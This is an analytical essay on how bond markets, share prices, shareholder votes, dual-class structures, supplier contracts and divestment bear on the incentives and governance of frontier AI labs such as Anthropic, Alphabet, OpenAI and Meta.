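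One more cheerful explanation, which Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that AI makes US government debt safer. They cite official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on mandatory spending such as pensions. Faster growth has the reverse effect, so bondholders should welcome it. If this were the main reason, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

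Two other studies make the result harder to interpret. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) started from an earlier version of the paper and added more open models, whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields again fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases, but they rose by about as much around the open ones, so the effect across all 47 was roughly zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back.

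The technology in open and closed models is similar, so Björkegren thinks investors may be reacting to who will profit from it or how it will spread. Because his sample is small, other events around the release dates could also explain the pattern.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, object that windows of several weeks pick up too much unrelated news. They used four estimates of the long-run real rate and looked at the three days around each of 26 releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in these windows, although they rose by 0.96 to 1.47 points over the whole period since their lows in 2020 and 2021.

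Three-day windows greatly reduce the influence of unrelated news, but investors also learn about AI on other days. In May 2026 a Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets were finally responding to the latest AI spending plans, and quoted Barclays research linking rising productivity and large investments to higher real rates. If announcements of new data centres push rates up and new models push them down, studies of model releases measure only part of AI's effect.

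Investors seem to respond to new AI models, but nobody can yet translate their response into a probability of disaster. Their response also puts little pressure on any individual lab to be careful, because a rise in interest rates across the economy would make data centres more expensive for careful and careless labs alike.

### Why share prices miss extinction

A lab's share price concerns one company, but it cannot measure the risk of extinction. An investor who bets against the shares because she is convinced the lab will destroy humanity may lose money if she is wrong, and won't be alive to collect her winnings if she is right. She could profit earlier if other investors became frightened and sold their shares, but then she would be betting on their fears rather than on extinction.

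The comparison between the two kinds of bonds also applies to shares, because money from either is useless after extinction. If an AI lab and a bakery would do equally well as long as humanity survived, a higher risk of extinction wouldn't make the lab's shares less attractive than the bakery's, even if the lab caused the risk. The risk could lower both share prices, because people would want to spend their money sooner, but the lab's managers would see no special penalty for having created it.

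Share prices are hard to interpret even when investors expect humanity to survive. If AI speeds up growth, companies may earn higher profits, but interest rates may also rise and make future profits worth less today. Chow and colleagues conclude that the overall effect could be to raise or lower share prices. Andrews and Farboodi found little reaction to the release of new AI models in either the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or the shares of the chip designer Nvidia.

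Shareholders also bear only a small part of the losses from a disaster that people survive, because they can lose no more than the value of their shares. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion lab that risks a $50 trillion disaster, the shareholders' expected loss is 0.1 percent of the share price, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

Now suppose the same lab faces a lawsuit with a 20 percent chance of costing it $50 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the share price should fall by about 1 percent. Investors would react ten times as strongly to the lawsuit as to the disaster risk, although the disaster's expected harm to society is five times the lawsuit's expected cost.

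Managers can therefore learn something from share prices about the risks of smaller disasters, lawsuits and regulation. A lab that expects its shares to fall after a data leak or a new law has a reason to prevent the leak, and to prepare for the law or lobby against it.

So far, there have been few chances to observe this at the leading labs. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began to threaten its revenue in February 2026, but the public could not buy its shares until November. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose share price also reflects its search and advertising businesses.

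Selling shares to the public forced Anthropic to describe its risks in detail. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus cover these risks, including the possibility that its own models act outside its control. Investors can account for these risks in the price they pay, but only to the extent that an accident would cost the company money.

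## Shareholder votes and who controls the companies

Managers learn little from a share price about what shareholders think of any one risk, because people buy and sell for many reasons. A vote on a specific question shows shareholders' views more clearly. But Broccardo and colleagues' finding in favour of voting assumes a binding vote on exactly the right question. American shareholders rarely get such a vote, and at several leading AI companies the founders could outvote the other shareholders anyway.

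### How a shareholder proposal works

Shareholders of a listed American company elect directors and vote on a few other matters at an annual meeting. Most vote in advance on a ballot the company sends them. For 84 years a federal rule, now called Rule 14a-8, has let shareholders put their own proposals on that ballot. To file a proposal, an investor must have held at least $25,000 worth of shares for a year, $15,000 worth for two years or $2,000 worth for three. The company prints the proposal, which can be up to 500 words long, with the board's reply.

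A company may leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot if it concerns the company's ordinary business, unless the proposal raises an important question of public policy. The boundary is vague, but an investor who asked a lab to delay a particular model would be more likely to have the proposal excluded than one who asked how the directors oversee AI. This may be one reason so many AI proposals are requests for a report.

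Shareholder proposals are usually only advisory, even when they win a majority. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) notes that companies can still feel pressure to take them seriously. Directors who ignore a large minority may lose votes at their next election, so a company sometimes offers a concession and the investor withdraws the proposal before the vote.

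*Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) gives the example of proxy access, the right of large long-term shareholders to put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot. Proxy access spread from 6 companies to about 800, largely through shareholder proposals. McRitchie is campaigning to keep Rule 14a-8, and his example is a favourable one because many of the proxy access proposals won majorities and the right costs a company very little.

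### AI proposals in 2026

Most of the AI proposals that reach a vote in the United States are at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. These three companies had more of them than ever in 2026, but average support fell to 7.6 percent, from 9.8 percent in 2025 and 21.4 percent in 2024, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote. Average support for shareholder proposals of all kinds at American companies rose to 27.9 percent in 2026, from 24.3 percent the year before, according to Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026).

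When investors voted on the same question in 2025 and 2026, the results hardly changed, so the latest fall in average support does not necessarily mean that they have lost interest in AI. A proposal at Amazon about the effect of data centres on its climate goals received 20.1 percent in 2025 and 18.4 percent in 2026. One about the data used to train AI went from 12.4 to 12.3 percent at Alphabet and from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta. The average fell partly because some other proposals had very little support, such as one at Alphabet about AI and water use, which received 1.5 percent. These comparisons cannot explain the much larger fall after 2024.

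A change in procedure also affected which proposals reached the ballot. Until November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, whether it would object. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and the SEC's staff agreed on only five. The staff then stopped answering most such requests. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none came to a vote.

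None of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet would have slowed its research or set conditions for releasing a model. Four were explicitly about AI, covering water, misinformation, training data and the board's duties. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) contains the arguments on both sides. In the misinformation proposal, the Canadian investment firm Vancity asked for an outside assessment of how the company could reduce false AI-generated content. The board replied that Alphabet had run over 350 exercises in 2025 to find harmful outputs and already worked with independent evaluators. Shareholders who believed this had little reason to want another assessment, and the proposal received 9.3 percent of the vote.

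The pension plan of the United Church of Canada wanted the audit committee of Alphabet's board to take formal responsibility for AI risks, including risks to human rights. It complained that Alphabet had removed human rights from its committees' official duties in October 2025. The board answered that all its directors oversee AI, with help from a risk committee also created that October. Only 3.7 percent voted for the proposal. Glass Lewis suggests that investors thought the audit committee had enough to do, so some may have wanted more oversight of AI, but not from that committee.

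### Recounting the votes at Alphabet

Another proposal at Alphabet concerned the governments that use its cloud and AI services. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) describes a coalition of more than 40 investors who wanted a report on whether gaps in the company's rules could help governments spy on, censor or target people. They cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. They also doubted that Alphabet could see what governments did with its tools, the same problem Anthropic had with the Pentagon.

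The coalition managed $1.15 trillion, but it directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05 percent of a company worth $4.4 trillion. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, also announced that it would vote for the proposal against the board's advice, but the proposal received only 6 percent of the vote.

Alphabet has dual-class shares, meaning some carry more votes than others. Its Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares have none. Insiders own almost all of Class B, which makes up 6.9 percent of the company's shares but 58.9 percent of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7 percent of the votes between them. The largest outside holder, the fund manager BlackRock, has 2.5 percent.

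*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how much difference this made, using the vote totals that the company filed with the SEC. The most popular of the AI proposals came from a conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, which wanted a report on the risks of using data unethically to train AI. It received 1,511 million votes out of 12,370 million:

1,511 / 12,370 = 12.2 percent.

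(Glass Lewis's slightly higher figure is consistent with leaving out the 52 million abstentions.) The Class B shares had 8,358 million votes. If their owners cast all of these with the board, the other shareholders cast 4,012 million, and support among them was

1,511 / (12,370 − 8,358) = 37.7 percent.

The assumption about Class B gives the highest possible estimate of support among the other shareholders. If some Class B votes went unused, the other shareholders cast more than 4,012 million votes, and if some supported the proposal, fewer than 1,511 million of the votes in favour came from other shareholders. Support among them was therefore below 38 percent, so the proposal would have failed even if the founders had not voted. If each Class B share had carried one vote, the proposal would have received about 31 percent.

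The same calculation gives at most 18.5 percent support for the proposal on government customers. The founders' votes widened both defeats, but most of the other votes also went against the proposals. A vote at Amazon, which has only one class of shares, supports this interpretation. Its data centre proposal received 18.4 percent, while a similar one at Alphabet received 7.4 percent with Class B shares included and up to 22.6 percent without them.

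The founders did decide the vote on a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote. It received 31 percent overall, but up to 96 percent of the votes outside Class B, and would have passed with about 79 percent if each Class B share had carried a single vote. A similar proposal failed at Meta with 26.5 percent, although Glass Lewis calculates that most independent shareholders supported it there too. Without the founders' extra votes, other shareholders could therefore win, but the AI proposals would still need their support to pass.

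The extra votes can also affect the next ballot. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may leave out a proposal that received less than 5 percent when shareholders last voted on it, and this minimum rises to 15 percent after a second vote and 25 percent after a third. The training data proposal received about 12 percent at Alphabet in both 2025 and 2026, so the company could leave it out in 2027. If the proposal had received 38 percent, Alphabet could not have used this rule to exclude it.

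### Why investors might vote for safety

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company should concentrate on making money and let its shareholders support good causes themselves. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), reply that this works only if shareholders can repair a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. Suppose a lab could prevent $50 million of expected harm by spending $10 million to protect a model from theft. If it paid the $10 million to its shareholders instead, and they gave all of it to the victims, they would make up for only $10 million of the harm. Shareholders who care about the victims should prefer the lab to spend the money on protection.

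Hart and Zingales conclude that managers should pursue what their shareholders want, including what they want for other people, and should find out by letting them vote. This is harder to apply to AI than to pollution, because shareholders would have to judge how dangerous a model is. Shareholders' wishes may also differ from those of everyone else the model affects, especially since share ownership is very unequal.

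Many people own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. Randall reports that in the year to June 2026, more than 900 funds let their investors choose how to vote, up from about 400 a year earlier. Just over 400,000 people had enrolled, a small fraction of the tens of millions of Americans who own funds.

A fund manager may have a financial reason to vote for safety even if nobody involved cares about strangers. *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), by James Hawley and Andrew Williams, developed the idea of a universal owner, an investor so diversified that it bears much of the harm one company in its portfolio does to the others. If a lab's model shuts down banks and airlines, a fund that also owns shares in those companies bears part of their losses, unlike an investor who owns only the lab.

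The earlier example of a release that earns $10 billion but does $50 billion of expected harm shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a fund owns 2 percent of every listed company. It gains $200 million from the release through its shares in the lab. If half the harm falls on other listed companies, the fund loses 2 percent of $25 billion, or $500 million, and should vote against the release. If only a tenth of the harm falls on them, the fund loses $100 million and should vote in favour. The fund breaks even when other listed companies bear a fifth of the harm.

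A universal owner therefore protects the public only to the extent that harm to the public also harms its portfolio. If AI let every company replace its staff with cheaper software, workers would lose their jobs, but profits might rise and the fund could gain. A diversified fund also has less reason than a founder to want one lab to beat another, because it owns shares in both. This could make it more patient about testing, but it could also lead it to welcome the labs' decision to stop competing and raise their prices.

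Fund managers may not act on these incentives, because almost all the benefit goes to their clients. If listed companies bear half the harm, stopping the release saves the clients $300 million. A manager who charges 0.05 percent of assets a year would earn only $150,000 more a year, which might not pay for the research needed to vote well. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst make this argument in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). They add that fund managers tend to defer to the companies they invest in, partly because they also want business from those companies, such as managing staff pensions.

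The votes at Alphabet are a poor test of the universal-owner argument because none of the AI proposals was about a disaster that could damage the whole economy. But they do suggest that Norway's fund, which owns shares worldwide, takes its votes more seriously than many other investors do.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, even if they all vote the same way. The company's prospectus and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describe its five classes of shares as follows.

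| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
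| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Investors in the November 2026 offering paid $93.5 billion for roughly 7 percent of the company. The prospectus warned them that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". The founders also each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, so their actual share of the votes is above 50.1 percent. Issuing more shares does not dilute Class F. The founders also keep Class F if they give away most of their wealth, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of his or her stake.

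Public shareholders have a deciding vote only when the founders can't reach a majority on how to use the Class F share, which then follows the votes of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

The seven business partners that invested alongside the public offering received only Class N shares, which carry no votes. If a partner sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they become Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. Google owns a rival lab, which is a good reason not to let it vote on Anthropic's affairs. But the partners also supply Anthropic with computing power and chips, and they can use that supply to put pressure on it without having votes.

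Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be the main check on the founders, since it elects most of the board and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. One of its five seats is vacant. The four trustees are a physicist, the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors and that the trust's governing agreement is not public.

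Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety, and points out that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. A month before the prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the employees' votes to break ties on some issues. Employees may know far more than outside investors about how carefully the company works, but most also own shares and would lose money if it slowed down.

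### OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI has no controlling founder, but a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential papers for a share sale but said that "it may be a while", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the foundation keeps its powers, buyers in that sale will not choose the board either.

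OpenAI's history shows that legal control has limits. In November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was chief executive again. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they tried to replace a popular chief executive.

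Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, although he owns less than a fifth of the company. Investors who disagree with him can sell their shares but cannot remove him. In 2022 the investment firm Altimeter urged Meta to spend no more than $5 billion a year on virtual reality. Meta cut thousands of jobs soon afterwards, but its virtual reality division lost about $16 billion the following year.

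SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, raised at least $75 billion from investors in June. Elon Musk has long held most of SpaceX's shareholder votes. In 2021 his trust had a little under half of its stock and about 78 percent of the voting power, according to a filing with the US communications regulator. One person can therefore have the final say over xAI's research, as Zuckerberg does over Meta's. Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and work with a board they mostly do not choose.

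### Does founder control make a lab safer?

Anthropic prepared the founders' extra votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Shareholders who care only about money could push a lab in a dangerous direction. In the earlier example, a release that risked a disaster still left the owners $9 billion better off on average. Founders who thought the risk unacceptable could refuse to go ahead with the release only if their shareholders could not replace them.

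Hart and Zingales warn that someone who cares only about profit can buy a responsible company and make money by dropping its costly precautions. Each shareholder may accept the offer even if she dislikes the plan, because her few shares will not decide whether the takeover succeeds. Founders with a majority of the votes can block it by refusing to sell.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms before it had public shareholders, so the refusal does not show how the company would act under its new structure. But it risked so much revenue that many ordinary shareholders might have opposed it, and the founders' votes now protect Amodei if he makes a similar decision.

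The same votes would protect him if he became careless. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the structure may shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but leaves decisions about safety and acceptable use to a small group. Founders can also be more eager to race than their investors. Meta's spending on virtual reality shows that a founder with enough votes can pursue an expensive project that shareholders want to cut, and a founder could do the same with a more powerful AI model.

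The financial evidence on founder control is inconclusive. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Over their first three years, those with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may accept weak voting rights mainly from companies they already expect to do well, so the extra votes may not have caused the difference. Share returns also exclude most of the harm a company does to outsiders.

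For now, giving outside shareholders more power would probably change little about AI safety, judging by how most of them voted at Alphabet and Amazon. Their power would matter more if the founders changed their minds, or if an accident persuaded investors to demand more caution. In either case, nobody could overrule Zuckerberg at Meta. Anthropic at least has a trust that can replace most of the directors, although the public has no say in choosing the trustees.

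Anthropic's shareholders also have a legal remedy that does not depend on winning a vote. Under Delaware law, investors who together own $2 million worth of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. Courts give directors a lot of freedom in striking this balance, and people who are harmed but own no shares cannot sue on these grounds.

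### The future of Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency, intrudes on state law, and has discouraged states and companies from developing their own arrangements. If the SEC abolishes the rule, state law and each company's own documents will determine whether investors can put a question on the ballot. No state currently requires companies to print shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

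Investors could still raise a question at the meeting where state law allows it, but most shareholders will already have voted by then. The SEC also wants to let managers use the votes of absent shareholders against proposals that are missing from the company's ballot. Shareholders could prevent this by ticking a box, but McRitchie objects that anyone who didn't would be treated as having agreed. Boards already benefit in a smaller way when shareholders express no preference. At Alphabet, a ballot returned with no choice marked on the AI proposals counted as a vote against them.

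The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, but it puts no dollar value on what the proposals achieve. McRitchie cites research in which a company's shares gained 1.3 percent when a corporate governance proposal passed. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $130 million, more than three times the SEC's estimate of yearly savings for all companies combined. But because the research covers governance proposals that passed, it is weak evidence of the value of AI proposals, which mostly ask for information and fail.

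For those proposals, the rule mainly provides a place on the ballot. That forces the board to answer in public, and it gave Norway's fund a proposal to support. Without that place, a coalition that owns 0.05 percent of Alphabet could still write letters or talk to journalists, but it would find it harder to learn how many other shareholders agreed.

The public comment period ended on 20 November, and the rule remained in force at the start of December. McRitchie thinks the SEC could take its final vote before the main season of shareholder meetings in spring 2027. Webb and Gambetta (2026) write in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* that opponents may then ask a court to suspend the change. They also report fears that states would compete to attract companies by giving shareholders fewer rights. Anthropic's new shareholders may never get to use the rule. The shares began trading on 19 November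 2026, so someone who bought them that day cannot meet the one-year minimum until November 2027.

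## Who supplies the capital and what withholding it does

Investors who cannot outvote a lab's founders can still refuse to fund the lab. How much this hurts the lab depends on who else is willing to fund it.

### Where the labs get their money

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers depend least on outside investors, because their parent companies earn large profits from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed outside money from the start, and much of it has come from hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centres. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Amazon supplied $50 billion, or 41 percent, of OpenAI's funding round in March 2026.

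Korinek and Vipra expected economies of scale to favour a few large labs, since a lab pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. But they pointed out that xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding, so newcomers could still catch up if they raised enough money.

Anthropic has raised money from many kinds of investor. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The memory-chip makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took part, along with asset managers such as Fidelity and Blackstone (Roytburg, 2026). Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is also an investor. After the company's first week on the stock market, the venture funds Menlo and Lightspeed each had a stake worth about $25 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

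Lenders provide much of the rest indirectly. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies own the buildings and chips and can finance them because Anthropic has promised to pay rent, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

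### Suppliers that bought shares

In November 2026 Anthropic and some of its earlier investors sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. Seven partners bought another 313 million at the same price: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which used the final prospectus.

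Nearly half of the partners' $26.0 billion was money they had already promised. Google paid about $10 billion, which reduced the further financing it had agreed to provide from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion likewise counted towards an earlier commitment of $5 billion. Anthropic received this $12.5 billion without having to meet the conditions previously attached to the money.

Amazon did not take part in the sale, but it owned about 14.6 percent of Anthropic afterwards, and Google owned about 13.4 percent. Much of Amazon's stake came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that the notes gave Amazon a claim on 1.84 billion shares, worth $152.8 billion at the offer price.

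Several partners have promised Anthropic more money if it meets certain conditions. The table combines the terms in Zinner's two accounts of the company's filings with the terms of the Broadcom agreement from *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

| Partner | Money on offer | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $10 billion more | Anthropic reaches revenue targets and meets terms in certain computing contracts |
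| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity |
| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion more | Suppliers deliver AMD's chips and put them to use |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in loans | Anthropic uses the loans only for rent on equipment from Broadcom |

All four conditions reward higher sales or more computing power. Broadcom's loans replace rent Anthropic would otherwise owe, so Anthropic never receives them as cash. They normally carry 9 percent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic borrowed $1 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion.

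### Why a supplier wants growth

A shareholder that also sells computing power to an AI company can gain from an expansion that other shareholders would oppose. Suppose Anthropic buys another $10 billion of computing from Google but earns only $6 billion from it. Anthropic loses $4 billion, and an investor who owns only Anthropic shares loses money too. Google, with a 13.4 percent stake, bears about $0.5 billion of the loss, but if it makes a $3 billion profit on the computing, it comes out about $2.5 billion ahead.

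The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that cloud providers benefit from rising demand whichever lab wins. They control the supply if computing power is scarce, and can sell more of it at a lower cost if it becomes cheap.

Anthropic's contracts also put pressure on it to grow, without anyone having to make a threat. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended filing in November put Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $276.2 billion over the coming years. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that it can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

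Anthropic's commitments require it to pay a total of about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. At its third-quarter pace, its revenue would be $68 billion a year. It therefore has to sell more or spend investors' money to pay for what it has ordered, even before it pays staff. Postponing a release will be expensive for a lab in this position.

None of this proves that a supplier has told Anthropic to move faster. Zinner points out that a supplier can have contractual rights without using them to apply pressure. Suppliers may not need to apply pressure if they can rent the capacity to someone else. Microsoft could probably do so if one lab slowed down, since its finance chief said in October that demand for its cloud services still exceeded supply.

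### How divestment raises the cost of capital

Divestment means selling or refusing to buy a company's shares because one objects to what the company does. Somebody still has to own those shares, so the effect depends on the remaining investors. Suppose the frontier labs make up 5 percent of the stock market, and investors with 10 percent of all the money refuse to own them. The other investors must then hold all the labs' shares, which rise from 5 to about 5.6 percent of their portfolios. They will accept this slightly greater exposure to bad news about AI only if the share price falls, which raises the expected return on each dollar they invest, and that return is the labs' cost of capital.

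The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), calculate the size of the effect from three inputs:

- *q*, the fraction of all wealth that belongs to investors who refuse the shares
- *m*, the targeted companies' fraction of the stock market
- *k*, the correlation between the targeted companies' returns and those of other shares.

Let *P* be the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. In a standard model where the targeted shares are as volatile as the whole market, the cost of capital rises by

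*P* × *m* × (1 − *k*²) × *q* / (1 − *q*).

The last part, *q* / (1 − *q*), measures how much more the remaining investors have to hold. Investors don't mind holding more of one share and less of another if the two nearly always rise and fall together, so they need hardly any compensation when the correlation, *k*, is close to 1.

For American shares, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated an increase in the cost of capital of less than half a basis point, or 0.005 percentage points. To raise it by a full percentage point, socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of all investable wealth. The two economists also studied companies that had gained or lost status as socially responsible investments, and detected no effect on their cost of capital.

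For the frontier labs, suppose *P* is 5 percent and *k* is 0.7. With *m* at 5 percent and *q* at 10 percent, as in the example, the formula gives an increase of 0.014 percentage points. But AI shares are probably more volatile than the market. If their price swings are twice as large, the effect is four times as large, or about 0.057 points. If half of all investors also refused, it would be 0.51 points.

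A simple way to value a share is to divide next year's payout by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate of the payouts. If a tenth of investors refuse to buy, the required return rises by 0.057 percentage points. With a gap of 4 points, that lowers the share price by 1.4 percent, and Anthropic would have received about $1.3 billion less than the $91.6 billion it raised from the public. If half of all investors had refused, the price would have been 11 percent lower and the company would have received about $10 billion less. The effect is larger for a company whose profits lie further in the future, because the gap is smaller. With a gap of 2 points, the price falls by 2.8 percent when a tenth of investors refuse.

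### What divestment could buy

Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading, so divestment by a tenth of all investors would lower its value by 1.4 percent, or about $22 billion. Managers who maximise market value would therefore adopt a safeguard that cost $10 billion if it brought all the divesting investors back.

Slowing capability research would cost a lab far more than adding a safeguard. If a lab delayed all its future payouts by a year, and investors required a return of 9 percent, its value would fall by about 8 percent, or $132 billion. Under the same assumptions, investors with about 41 percent of all wealth would have to divest before the delay became worthwhile for the lab. The 41 percent figure is an underestimate because it ignores any customers who would move to a rival during that year. Divestment is therefore more likely to persuade a lab to add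 a safeguard than to slow its capability research.

In Broccardo and colleagues' model, a binding vote works better than exit unless most shareholders are purely selfish. But exit may be investors' only option when a founder controls the votes. Selling Anthropic shares gives up very little influence, while selling Amazon shares gives up a vote that counts, perhaps to a buyer who cares less about safety.

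### Old shares and new money

Most share trading gives the company no money, because the buyer pays another investor. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, but the higher price added nothing to what the company had raised at $83. A lower price would matter later if the company wanted to sell more shares or pay its staff with them.

In a share sale like the one in November, most of the money goes to the company, so somebody who refuses to take part withholds funds from it unless another buyer takes her place. In November, many buyers were willing to. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range. A day later the company set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares to 980 million,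 raising $81 billion before the banks bought extra shares. If refusals had cut the sale by $20 billion, it would still have raised about as much as planned.

Large partners are harder to replace. If Google had refused to invest its $10 billion, Anthropic could probably have found the money elsewhere in November, but few other companies could also have supplied the computing power. A refusal by a hyperscaler could therefore hurt a lab much more than the formula for divestment implies. So far the hyperscalers have had strong commercial reasons to keep supplying both money and computing power.

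### South Africa and coal

Earlier campaigns suggest that refusing new money works better than selling old shares. In the 1980s, opponents of apartheid persuaded many universities and pension funds to sell shares in American companies that did business in South Africa. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan, found that this had little effect on the value of the companies or on South Africa's financial markets.

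The banks had a much faster effect. In the summer of 1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The rand fell sharply, and by September the government had suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. Chase was under pressure from campaigners, but it also worried that political unrest had made the loans too risky. South African borrowers were vulnerable because they needed to renew a lot of debt at once and could not quickly find other lenders.

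Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found a similar effect in the coal industry. Their paper, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, covers banks that had promised to stop financing coal. Coal companies that relied on these banks borrowed less, which suggests that they could not easily replace the loans. They also became more likely to close plants.

Expensive capital can also make a company behave worse. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue, in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), found that heavily polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing costs rose. A company short of cash may keep running an old plant because it cannot afford a cleaner one, and an AI lab in the same position might spend less on testing. But a coal plant can run for years without much new investment, whereas a lab that wants a more powerful model must pay for more computing power. Withholding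 money could therefore slow a lab's research and weaken its safeguards.

### What shareholders punish

Investors react much more strongly when they think AI spending won't be profitable. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent on 29 October 2026 after its third-quarter results. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes the fall to earnings and revenue below analysts' forecasts. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, instead blames capital spending that exceeded forecasts by nearly $19 billion. The two explanations are hard to separate because investors worry more about high spending when sales disappoint.

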